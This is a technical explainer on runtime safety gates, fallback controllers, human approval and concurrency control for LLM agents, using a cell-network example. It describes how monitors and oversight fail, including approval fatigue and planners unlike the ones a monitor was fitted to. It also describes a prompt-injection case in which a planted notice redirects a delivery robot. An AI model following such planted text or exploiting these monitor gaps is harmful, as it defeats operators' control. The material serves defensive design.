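Multi-Agent gatekeeper builds a safety guarantee on plans that end safely. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, developed it for aircraft that fly in formation behind a leader. It uses no LLM. The leader follows a path that somebody has checked in advance, and each follower repeats these steps:

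1. It receives the committed trajectories of all the other aircraft.
2. It plans the route it would like to fly, which may be unsafe further on.
3. It adds a backup, a manoeuvre that leaves this route at some point and joins the leader's safe path. Among the possible switching points, it picks the latest one that gives a valid trajectory.
4. It commits to the new trajectory if there is a valid one. Otherwise it continues the trajectory it committed to before.

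A trajectory is valid if it avoids all obstacles, reaches the leader's path and stays there, and keeps a minimum distance from every other aircraft's committed trajectory, including its backup. The proof of safety is by induction. All aircraft start with valid trajectories. At each step, a follower either switches to another valid trajectory or keeps the one it has, so no step can lead to a collision.

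The proof assumes that every aircraft receives the others' trajectories without delay, that no two plan at the same moment, and that planning takes negligible time. It also assumes that the obstacles are known and stationary, that the aircraft follow their trajectories, and that the leader's path leaves room for followers to join it at a safe distance.

Gatekeeper avoided collisions in all 100 simulated flights with one leader and two followers. Two standard control methods avoided collisions in 68 and 22 of the same scenarios, and the safer one kept closer to the formation than gatekeeper did. Three small quadcopters also flew through a narrow gate five times without a collision, but they followed trajectories calculated beforehand, so this did not test planning in flight.

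The cell network doesn't meet these assumptions, because nobody commits in advance to the calls they will make. But a builder can still copy the main rule and approve a plan only if it includes a safe way to end that has been checked against everyone else's committed plans. If a new plan is not approved, the old one is a reasonable default, as long as its conditions still hold.

### Switching to another controller

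A plan may become unsafe after it is released. Engineers have long handled this with the Simplex architecture, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies to recent AI systems. A capable but unverified controller runs the system as long as safety conditions hold. If those conditions are about to fail, a verified controller takes over. The verified controller can be much less capable because it only has to keep the system safe.

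For the cells, the second controller could be a short program that wakes A and returns its load. Suppose new calls can add up to 0.1 units per second to B, and A needs 30 seconds to wake and take back its load. B can rise by 3 units in that time, so the program has to start when B reaches 92. Starting at the contract's lower limit of 93 would be too late. The program also needs direct access to the cells and its own reading of B's load, or the problem that stopped the agent might stop the program too. The program's commands must still appear in the gate's record.

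A gate without such a controller doesn't provide the same protection. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from LLMs, borrows Simplex's separation between a proposer and an independent judge, but states that it does not inherit the guarantees of a verified system.

For many tasks nobody has a verified controller. Pandya and colleagues train a fallback instead, in a system called ReGuard. It uses a margin that becomes negative when the system fails, which for B would be 95 minus the load. For each state, the best achievable outcome is

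V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

If the best response from now on lets B peak at 92, V is 3. If V is negative, no action can still prevent an overload. ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each proposed action by trial and error in a simulator. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action it estimates to be safest.

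ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a simple driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues used it to protect three base models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining it for each one. With all three, it led to more successful drives than the alternatives. A monitor that stopped the simulation at the first sign of danger had fewer failures, but a real drive can't be ended that way, and the monitor led to no more completed drives than leaving the models unprotected.

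Adding a separate recovery policy to that monitor helped little, because the monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away. The monitor has to warn early enough for the particular recovery policy to work, so ReGuard learns the two together.

ReGuard is still no substitute for a verified controller. When it drove alone, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. It also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to do so. In a shopping simulation, ReGuard brought the cart under a $50 budget in seven of eight cases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in five, and GPT-4o matched ReGuard without special training. The method needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and a new safety limit would require retraining.

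### Asking a person

An engineer can use information that no program has, such as news of a concert by the river. But the engineer needs time, and the network has to be safe in the meantime. Before release, the gate can leave A awake and wait. If A is asleep and B is at 94, the controller should wake A first, and the engineer can investigate afterwards. Every request also needs a default for when nobody answers.

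A request that the engineer approves still has to go back through the gate, as in Progressive Risk Vesting. If the engineer took four minutes to answer, the request also needs a new reading. PRGA's tests do not cover this because they end when the gate hands over the request.

Too many handovers make the review worthless. PRGA handed over 5% of decisions in the energy-saving simulation. At that rate, a gate that decides every 20 seconds would make 216 requests a day, or about one every seven minutes.

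Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set had 125 actions by coding agents. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions to review let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. This difference follows from the assumed fatigue curve rather than from data on people, so the best review rate for a real team is unknown.

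*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic see approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft recommends escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions.

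The operator can check the log for this problem. If engineers approve nearly everything within a few seconds, they have probably stopped reading. The operator can also insert an occasional test request that engineers should refuse. The name of the command alone would tell the engineer very little, so a useful prompt for the cells would state that A will sleep for an hour, that B will go from 70 to 90 with a limit of 95, and that the second agent has 10 more units waiting.

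### When one fallback breaks another agent's plan

A fallback that is safe for one agent may interfere with another. Suppose both radio agents respond to trouble on B by sending 10 units to a third cell, C, which has room for 15. Either fallback works alone, but if B's meter sticks at a high reading, both start at the same time and C receives 20 units.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related problem with vehicles. Most safety filters check local conditions, such as whether the car will hit something, so a command that passes may still leave the car unable to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas or finish within its remaining budget.

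To avoid such clashes, each agent can publish its fallback with its plan, and the gate can reserve the capacity the fallback would need. If 10 of C's 15 spare units were reserved for the first agent, the gate would reject a second plan that also relied on 10. The reserved capacity sits idle most of the time, but without it the fallback might not work when needed.

The same record protects agents that rely on A staying asleep. If a maintenance agent asks to take A apart during the night, the record shows that the energy-saving plan needs A as its fallback. The gate should refuse the maintenance until the energy-saving agent has another safe way to relieve B. Log entries can reveal a missed dependency, for example when one agent's fallback repeatedly triggers another's. Before deployment, a builder can look for these cases by triggering all the fallbacks at once in a simulator and checking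 every cell's load.

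## Rechecking approvals that other agents' changes have overtaken

Two plans can also clash before either agent needs a fallback. Suppose the plan to put cell A to sleep needs an engineer's signature after approval and before release, and the gate's record includes only released plans.

| Time | Event | Load on B |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00:00 | The gate computes 70 + 20 = 90 and approves the sleep plan | 70 |
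| 22:00:05 | The second agent asks to move 10 units. The gate computes 70 + 10 = 80, approves the move and releases it | 70 |
| 22:00:15 | The 10 units arrive | 80 |
| 22:00:20 | The engineer signs. Releasing the sleep plan now would bring B to 100 | 80 |

Both approvals were correct when the gate gave them. At first B had 25 spare units and the sleep plan needed 20. Five seconds later, no released plan had a claim on B, so another 10 units fitted. The first approval is now stale, but its snapshot is still within the age limit, because the reading is 20 seconds old and the contract allows 30.

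The gate could reserve 20 units on B as soon as it approves the sleep plan. The second agent would then have to wait for the engineer, who might refuse to sign. Without a reservation, the gate has to check again just before release.

### Three guards at the point of release

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare three guards for this last check.

- An any-change guard blocks the release if anything in the system has changed since the planner read its data.
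- A version guard blocks it if the particular data that the planner read has changed. Like PRGA, it detects this by comparing version numbers.
- A condition guard evaluates the safety condition again with current data and ignores all other changes.

| Change while the plan waits | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rises from 70 to 80 | Block | Block | Block, because 100 > 95 |
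| B rises from 70 to 72 | Block | Block | Allow, because 92 ≤ 95 |
| A cell across town changes its settings | Block | Allow | Allow |

All three prevent the overload, but they differ in how much harmless work they block. People start and end calls on B all the time, so its load will rarely stay the same for 20 seconds. A version guard would block almost every plan, and so would PRGA's version check if each call raised the version number.

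Zheng and colleagues measured this difference with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. In the main experiment, a script proposed the correct action, and in most trials another program changed the data just before the write. In the table, unsafe writes are a share of all 3,520 decisions per method, and needless blocks are a share of the 1,600 decisions that involved a harmless change.

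| Check | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was useless here because the other program made its change between the check and the write. The guards prevent this by combining the check and the write in one database operation. For cell B, the command would have to be "add 20 units if B carries at most 75", and B's controller would have to carry it out as a single step.

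These percentages come from tests with a fixed mix of cases and the worst possible timing. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, since few changes fell in the short gap. But needless blocks remained a problem for the version guard. With 16 programs changing the data, they rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes grew from 10% to 70%.

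A version guard also needs the version number the planner saw, but the planner is an unreliable source for it. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. If it writes 18 instead of 17, and another program's change raises the version to 18, the numbers match and the guard allows a write based on old data. Unsafe writes got through in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions, but none did when the surrounding software recorded the version as it delivered the data.

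The condition guard misses hazards that its condition doesn't mention. Zheng and colleagues tried five of these, including an expired approval, and the guard let all five through. The other two guards stopped the three in which the record itself had changed. No guard caught the remaining two, which involved changes in a different table.

For cell B, that other table might be a list of approved moves that haven't arrived yet. The condition should include this list, and both radio agents' moves should lock B's record before checking it. In the study, a guard that also looked in the second table still failed in all 100 trials in which another program was halfway through a change there, because the guard read the state from before that change. The failures stopped when both programs had to lock the same record before checking.

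The gate's message after it blocks an action affects what the planner tries next. Four small models retried the same unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the gate reported only that the version had changed and the models received an outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the gate reported which condition had failed and the models received its current value.

### What serializability means

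If the two radio agents take turns, B cannot reach 100. If the sleep plan goes first, B rises to 90 and the gate refuses the second agent's 10 units. If the second agent goes first, B rises to 80 and the gate refuses the sleep plan. A run in which agents work at the same time is serializable if its outcome matches that of some run in which they take turns. Either order is acceptable, so B may end at 90 or 80 but not at 100.

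To check whether a run is serializable without trying every order, we can draw an arrow from one plan to another whenever the first has to come before the second. If the arrows don't form a loop, the run is serializable. Here, the sleep plan read B's load before the second agent changed it, so the sleep plan has to come first. But the second agent read B's load before the sleep plan changed it, so the second agent's plan has to come first too. The arrows form a loop, and no order satisfies both requirements.

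Serializability prevents only the errors that come from overlapping work. If the contract is wrong, agents can still overload B even when they take turns. A shared log can supply the order, but the gate still has to check each plan against the state left by earlier entries.

Databases mostly achieve serializability in one of two ways. Under two-phase locking, a transaction locks each item before reading or changing it and keeps all its locks until it commits. Several transactions may hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock blocks all other locks on it. If both radio agents hold read locks on B and then try to change it, each waits for the other. The system can end this deadlock only by making one of them start over.

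Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction runs without locks and keeps its changes in a private buffer. At commit, the database checks whether another transaction has overwritten data that this one read. If so, the database discards the buffered changes and runs the transaction again.

### Rechecking evidence, policy and authority

A database can protect only the data it stores, and an agent's plan usually depends on more than that. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, looks up a supplier's certificate, applies a spending policy and checks for a manager's approval. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the LLM is reasoning, the file doesn't change, so a check of its contents still passes. The gate therefore has to check separately that the certificate is still valid.

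The sleep plan depends on the same four kinds of input: B's load (data), the survey that set B's limit at 95 (evidence), the rule that A may sleep after 22:00 (policy), and the agent's permission to control A (authority). He and Yu offer two standards for rechecking them.

- The strict standard requires every value that the planner saw to be unchanged at commit.
- The compatible standard lets values change, but a program must recheck the plan against all the current values together.

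Changes need to be checked together because a plan can stay within a limit after either of two changes but exceed it after both. Suppose a plan would add 20 to B. After the plan is approved, B rises from 70 to 74 and an engineer lowers its limit from 95 to 92. With only the first change, the plan would bring B to 94, under the limit of 95. With only the second, it would bring B to 90, under the limit of 92. With both, it would bring B to 94, over the limit of 92.

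The strict standard would block the plan even if B had only risen to 72, but it ensures that the planner's reasons still hold. Under the compatible standard, the plan is acceptable now, but the planner might have chosen differently if it had seen the new values.

Each input also has to stay valid until the commit is complete. He and Yu allow four ways to ensure this:

- The input is in the same database, and a lock protects it.
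- Its issuer reserves it for this one plan. A permission service, for example, would promise not to revoke the permission until it has proof that the plan has committed or can no longer do so.
- The outside service takes part in the commit, so that either both sides go ahead or neither does.
- The issuer guarantees the input until a fixed time, and the builder can prove that the commit will finish before then.

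An ordinary expiry date isn't enough, because the issuer may revoke the permission earlier.

He and Yu prove that their strict gate produces serializable results, and that for every commit there is a moment at which all the inputs were valid and unchanged. The main step in the proof is that the gate acquires every lock and reservation before it releases any, so if two plans conflict, the later one can't get its last lock until the earlier one has committed. Sorting the plans by the time of their last lock therefore gives a serial order.

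The theorem has seven assumptions, including that every input reaches the planner through a trusted recorder, that every program that changes a protected value takes the same locks, and that outside issuers keep their promises. An agent with its own password for B's control panel would break the locking assumption.

They also ran a prototype on 28 scripted sequences of events, 100 times each, and report no unjustified commits. The gate added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. An ordinary database with serializable transactions approved every plan whose policy had changed, because it had no record of the policy.

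One of the 28 results looks wrong. It involves an order for 60 units when the existing exposure is 45 and the cap is 80. He and Yu report that the compatible gate approved the order every time because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the sum is 105. Earlier in the paper, they use the same numbers as an example of an order that fails. Either the results table contains a mistake or the prototype approved an invalid order, so their claim of no unjustified commits needs to be rechecked.

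### Why starting over costs more for an agent

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, so waiting for a lock or rerunning the transaction takes little time. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that an agent may spend minutes on LLM inference. A lock then blocks other agents for minutes, and restarting means repeating the same reasoning. Conflicts are also more frequent because agents read widely. An agent that searches a whole code repository before changing one file can lose its work if any other file changes.

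When a database retries a transaction, it also reruns the same code, whereas an LLM may produce a different plan the second time. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) note in *Tracking State Footprints* that nobody can replay an agent's run exactly. Optimistic control also keeps changes in a buffer so that it can discard them after a conflict. An agent may have no buffered changes to discard, because if it has to see how B responds to its first 5 units before it sends more, it must actually move those units.

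In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues on a live computing cluster, one agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software image while another was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services to repair before the copy existed, and the second copied the faulty image just before the first repaired it. The agents changed different objects and both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

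| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic control with rerun | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

Optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of the second agent's work. CoAgent notified that agent about the repaired image, and the agent changed the one setting that depended on it.

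### How CoAgent and S-Bus find and resolve conflicts

To detect a conflict, the system needs to know what each agent has read, not just the order of tasks. Mraz and colleagues had agents remove an outdated feature from a web framework, using a plan that fixed the order of tasks but ignored some of the data they shared. Running the tasks in parallel took about 40% less time but caused errors. After the planner added the missing dependencies, the work succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks in sequence.

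CoAgent gets this information from the tools, which declare what they read and write, and a layer between the agents and the tools keeps track of it. CoAgent also ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notification, decides whether the change matters, and repairs only the affected steps. Notifications never go the other way, because two agents could then keep overturning each other's work forever. If changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them using a reversal script that each tool prepares in advance. An irreversible action has to wait until all higher-ranked agents have committed.

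Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of taking turns, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

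CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that agents never make this mistake, and it covers only the state after all agents have finished. Changes take effect immediately, so B could reach 100 and drop calls before the notified agent repairs its plan. For a hard limit such as 95, a builder should keep a condition guard at B and use notifications so that the planner doesn't have to start over.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) avoids the need for declarations by using a server that holds the agents' shared items and logs every web request an agent makes to read one. When an agent commits work, S-Bus checks whether any item in that agent's log has changed since the agent read it. If so, S-Bus rejects the commit, and the agent has to reread the item and redo its work. In Khan's example, several agents are fixing a bug and one of them switches the shared database design from PostgreSQL to SQLite. S-Bus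 then rejects a migration script that another agent wrote for the old design.

The log is easy to add to an existing system, but it misses many of the items agents use. Agents often use information they fetched earlier, and only 26.1% of the items they referred to in a step appeared as requests in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session captures more, though Khan puts the upper limit on coverage below 70% after allowing for agents that claim to have used items they didn't.

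S-Bus works well for the reads it sees. In a test on planning data systems, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated view of the shared items without S-Bus's check, compared with none of 638 with it. Better consistency didn't always improve the work. When each agent wrote its own item, the results were coherent with or without fresh data. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, LLM judges found contradictions in every result with S-Bus and in 85.6% of results without it, because S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including the contradictory ones. Khan recommends S-Bus only if each agent has its own item to write. The cell network doesn't meet this condition, because both radio agents change B's load.

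### Plans that hold over several steps

A check at release covers one moment, but cell A sleeps for an hour. The driving planner in *Steins;Gate Drive* has a similar problem, because traffic can change while a selected future is in force. Before each action, a program tests whether that future, called the forecast, is still valid. The forecast becomes invalid if any of the following is true:

- Its time horizon has run out.
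- A validity condition no longer holds, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front.
- An abort condition has come true, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds.
- The scene has drifted too far from the forecast, according to a score that combines lost distance, lost time to collision and being in the wrong lane.

The program then takes a precalculated fallback action within one step and asks the LLM for a new forecast.

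The simulation used GPT-5.4 mini and tested horizons from 1 to 12 seconds, with ten runs of 20 steps at each horizon. With a horizon of 1 second, the LLM calls took 3.07 seconds longer than the forecast lasted. At 4 seconds, the calls took about as long as the forecast lasted, so the planner could keep up with the traffic. Longer horizons made the car more cautious, and its average speed fell from 73.4 km/h at 1 second to 68.7 at 4 seconds and 50.0 at 12 seconds.

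There were no collisions at any horizon, but there were also none when the same model chose every action without a forecast. With ten runs per setting, the true share of collision-free runs could be as low as 72%. *Steins;Gate Drive* attributes the car's safety to the validity and abort conditions, because there were still no collisions with the drift score switched off. But no experiment switched off the conditions themselves, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

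The method still suits the sleep plan, because the short program that wakes A could test the plan's conditions at every load reading without waiting for the LLM.

### Outside services without version numbers or atomic writes

All three guards need some support from the system they protect. Suppose the third cell, C, belongs to another company. C's interface reports its load and accepts moves, but it has no version numbers or commands like "add 10 units if there is room". The gate can read C's load and then send the move. If one of the other company's agents adds load between those steps, C may overload even though the gate's check was correct.

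Mraz and colleagues point out that the effects of such a service are visible to everyone at once and that only a further action can undo them. Moving the 10 units back doesn't restore the calls C dropped in the meantime. Retrying after a lost reply is safe only if repeating the command has no additional effect.

He and Yu prove that no gate can fully solve this problem. If a gate can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one and sometimes approves a plan in the safe one, it will also sometimes approve it in the unsafe one. It can avoid unsafe approvals only by never approving the plan in either situation. Their design refuses a plan if it can't verify an input.

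An operator who can't accept that many refusals can still make the gap smaller:

- All of the operator's own agents can take the same lock before they send anything to C, which leaves only the other company's agents to interfere.
- The gate can read C's load immediately before sending. In Zheng and colleagues' test with random timing, a separate check of this kind rarely failed, but their gap was within one local database. A request to another company takes longer, and an attacker could choose the moment.
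- The gate can keep a margin. If C has room for 15 units and others might add 4 while the command is on its way, the gate should count on only 11.
- The operator can ask the other company to offer reservations. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to let agents stage, check and reverse changes.

Any remaining chance of an overload should count toward the plan's risk limit. The operator can estimate it from records of how often C's load jumps by more than the margin while a command is in transit.

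## Requalifying the contract when the planner changes

The operator's records describe one planner's behavior as well as the network's. If the operator puts a different LLM into the energy-saving agent, the new planner may request larger moves, choose other times and behave differently when the gate refuses a request. Some parts of the contract layer will work as before. Requalification means running new tests on the other parts before the new planner gets the old one's authority.

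### What carries over to a new planner

The check that B stays at or below 95 adds a few numbers and compares the sum with the limit. The result is the same whichever LLM proposed the move, which is why Ciliberto and colleagues can state their guarantees for every agent. The check keeps B within the limit only if the rule is correct and the planner has no other route to cell B.

| Part of the contract layer | With a new planner |
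|---|---|
| Load limit on B | Carries over under the two conditions above |
| List of write paths | Needs a new review if the planner gets new tools or permissions |
| Threshold set from past plans | Needs new cases |
| Monitor that learned the agent's habits | Needs new recordings |
| Risk scores from the planner | Need a new comparison with outcomes |
| Refusals and questions to engineers | Need a new count |
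| Retry limit | Carries over, but the planner may use its retries differently |

Changing the planner can cause problems even if the new one is safe, because it may score risk differently. PRGA, the gate for mobile networks, requires more evidence when the planner's risk score differs from its own by more than 0.15. If the old planner's scores stayed within 0.10 of the gate's and the new planner's are always 0.20 below the gate's, every request that reaches this check will need extra evidence.

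A new planner can affect even thresholds that seem unrelated to it. Engineers set the 4-unit margin for B's meter by comparing its reading with the true load on 19 evenings. If the meter sometimes sticks at a low value, a planner that waits for the lowest reading before proposing a move will pick those moments more often than chance would, so the errors it meets will be larger than those on 19 ordinary evenings.

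### How the rate of unsafe commits changes

The share of proposals that become unsafe commits is

(share of proposals that are unsafe) × (share of unsafe proposals that the gate misses)

A new planner can change both factors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals if the gate also refuses 5% of safe plans.

| Planner | Unsafe proposals | Share missed | Unsafe commits | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
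| Old | 20 | 5% | 1 (0.1%) | 68 |
| New, same miss rate | 100 | 5% | 5 (0.5%) | 140 |
| New, higher miss rate | 100 | 20% | 20 (2%) | 125 |

The miss rate can rise without any change to the gate if the new planner makes more of the kinds of unsafe proposal that the gate often misses. Suppose 18 of the old planner's 20 unsafe proposals were moves that were too large, and the gate caught them all. The other two relied on a stuck meter, and the gate caught one of them, so it missed one in 20. If 40 of the new planner's 100 unsafe proposals rely on a stuck meter, the same gate catches half of those 40 and misses 20 in 100.

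For example, Xiao and colleagues' contracts caught a much smaller share of unsafe runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for all 23 models combined.

The refusal count is a poor guide to which row of the table applies. It rises from 68 to 140 if the gate catches the new errors as well as it caught the old ones, and only to 125 if it doesn't. An operator who sees fewer refusals than expected might conclude that the new planner is better, even though more of its errors are getting through.

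Conformal thresholds, including SafeCommit's, have the same weakness because they require the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable. Suppose 90% of the new planner's proposals resemble the old cases and 10% are of a kind that never appeared among them. A threshold calibrated to 1% on the old cases does not bound the error rate on that 10%. In the worst case, all of them are unsafe and pass, so unsafe proposals that pass make up 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9% of all proposals.

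### How much planners differ in safety

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026) compared 23 models as planners for robots. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison used a harder set of 1,044. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table, which reaches the goal but is dangerous, or put it safely in a drawer. The planner gets a formal description of the situation but has to work out the danger for itself. A program with fixed rules then checks whether the plan works and whether any step triggers a danger.

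Five models produced workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks, and the table shows four of them. The last column is calculated from the other two, except for Gemini, whose dangerous share comes directly from the study.

| Planner | Tasks with a workable plan | Workable plans that were safe | Tasks with a workable but dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 18.5% |
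| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | about 71% | 28–29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 48.2% | at least 47% |

If an operator replaced GPT-5 with the DeepSeek model, task success would hardly change, but the gate would receive more than twice as many dangerous plans. The percentages won't apply to a real deployment, because every DESPITE task contains a danger. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

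Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to a product:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks with a workable plan, and SI is the share in which the model avoids the danger, whether or not its plan works. The share with a workable but dangerous plan is then about F × (1 − SI), so a planner can become more dangerous by becoming more competent. The small Llama-3.2-3B had F = 0.5% and SI = 41.4%, so the formula gives about 0.3% of tasks. Llama-3.1-405B avoided danger more often, with SI = 52.0%, but its F was 52.5%, so the formula gives about 25%.

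This also affects the gate's miss rate. A dangerous plan from a weak planner usually also contains an invalid step, so a schema or precondition check stops it. The gate's record then looks excellent, even though the gate has rarely been tested on a dangerous plan that was otherwise valid.

Changing the reasoning setting or tool list is also a reason to requalify the contract, because it can affect the planner much as replacing the model does. Turning on extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's rate of workable plans by 47.8 percentage points and its rate of safe plans by 37.4, but lowered Qwen3-235B's rates by 9.2 and 4.9. In a separate test with seven models, adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the planner's options reduced planning ability and danger avoidance.

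### When a newer version keeps agreements less well

A gate often gives the planner something to return later, such as an approval identifier that expires after 30 seconds. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on such duties in *CONTRACTBENCH*. For example, a tool returns a signed web address or a session token, and the agent must use it unaltered before it expires. Each model attempted each of the 33 tasks three times.

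| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the best) | 77.8% |

According to Wang and colleagues, the three GPT-5 versions share a pretrained base and differ only in later training. GPT-5.1 still lost 22 percentage points, mostly because it changed or omitted values it should have passed on exactly. GPT-5.2's small lead over GPT-5 could be chance, especially since the 99 runs cover only 33 tasks.

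ContractBench tests the agent and has no commit gate. If a planner corrupts an approval identifier, a sound gate will refuse the request, so the network stays safe but less work gets done. An operator who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 might see cell A stay awake on many more nights and wrongly suspect the load limits.

### One gate, two planners

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a gate still works when the planner changes. Its gate compares each robot action with an operator-signed mission that lists the permitted objects, areas, limits and times. Suppose the mission is to take a package to Room 101, and the robot reads a planted notice that redirects deliveries to Room 103. A safety check would allow the robot to drive to Room 103 because doing so is physically safe, but the signed mission doesn't permit it.

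The planners were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024. Each faced six types of attack with ten runs per type. In one condition the planted text came from fixed templates, and in the other a second copy of the planner's model rewrote the text after seeing how the planner had responded. The table gives the runs in which the planner proposed an action outside the mission.

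| Planner | Fixed text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The gate refused all 109 of these actions. Qwen produced nearly four times as many as Haiku, but this did not affect the result because the gate checks each action against a list, regardless of which planner proposed it. Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary. The 109 actions come from only five types of attack, because the sixth never worked on either planner, and the gate has not yet run in a full robot simulator.

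An early Haiku run also exposed a gap in the mission, which omitted the operator's condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low. The planner proposed a return, and the gate approved it, correctly applying the mission as written. Once the mission included the condition, the gate refused the same recorded action. A rule may look complete for years because the old planner never proposed the action it fails to cover, so changing the planner tests the contract as well as the new planner.

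### ProbGuard, a monitor that learns an agent's habits

A rule about B's load describes the network. Some monitors also use a learned model of how the agent usually behaves, which a new planner can make inaccurate. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this type, with a household robot as one example.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
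2. The software records the agent at work and counts how often each state follows another. In the example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove came on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is about 17%.
3. While the agent runs, the software uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state. If the chance is below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

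Step 2 produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its probabilities combine the surroundings' behaviour with the planner's choices.

For the cells, suppose A is asleep and B is close to its limit. At each load reading, the old planner has a 90% chance of waking A, and B has a 1% chance of overloading first. Otherwise nothing changes until the next reading. The chance that B overloads before A wakes is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. If a new planner has only a 19% chance of waking A at each reading, the chance of overload rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19), or 5%. A monitor that learned from the old planner will still report 1.1%.

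Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the household version with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% without the monitor to 14.1% with warnings, while completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. The warnings work only if the planner acts on them, so their effect may change with the planner even if the monitor's probabilities are right.

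The ProbGuard paper describes its method as policy-agnostic because it makes no assumptions about how an agent chooses its actions. But the probabilities the method learns describe one agent's behavior. In the household experiment, the monitor was tested on the same GPT-4o-mini agent whose recordings it had learned from. A driving experiment also used a single system, Apollo, which contains no LLM. Neither experiment shows how well the monitor would work on an agent it was not fitted to.

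Refitting takes a lot of data if the operator wants a guarantee. The experiments used 30 recordings per task, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. ReGuard, the learned fallback system, may depend less on the planner, since it protected three models without retraining.

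### How often the question comes up

*The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, reported that GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The news site The Decoder adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

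The cells yield one load record per night, so collecting 299 cases takes about ten months. Six models could lead the index in that time, at seven weeks each, though an operator doesn't have to adopt every new leader. Seven weeks provide only 49 cases. If none of those cases fails, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

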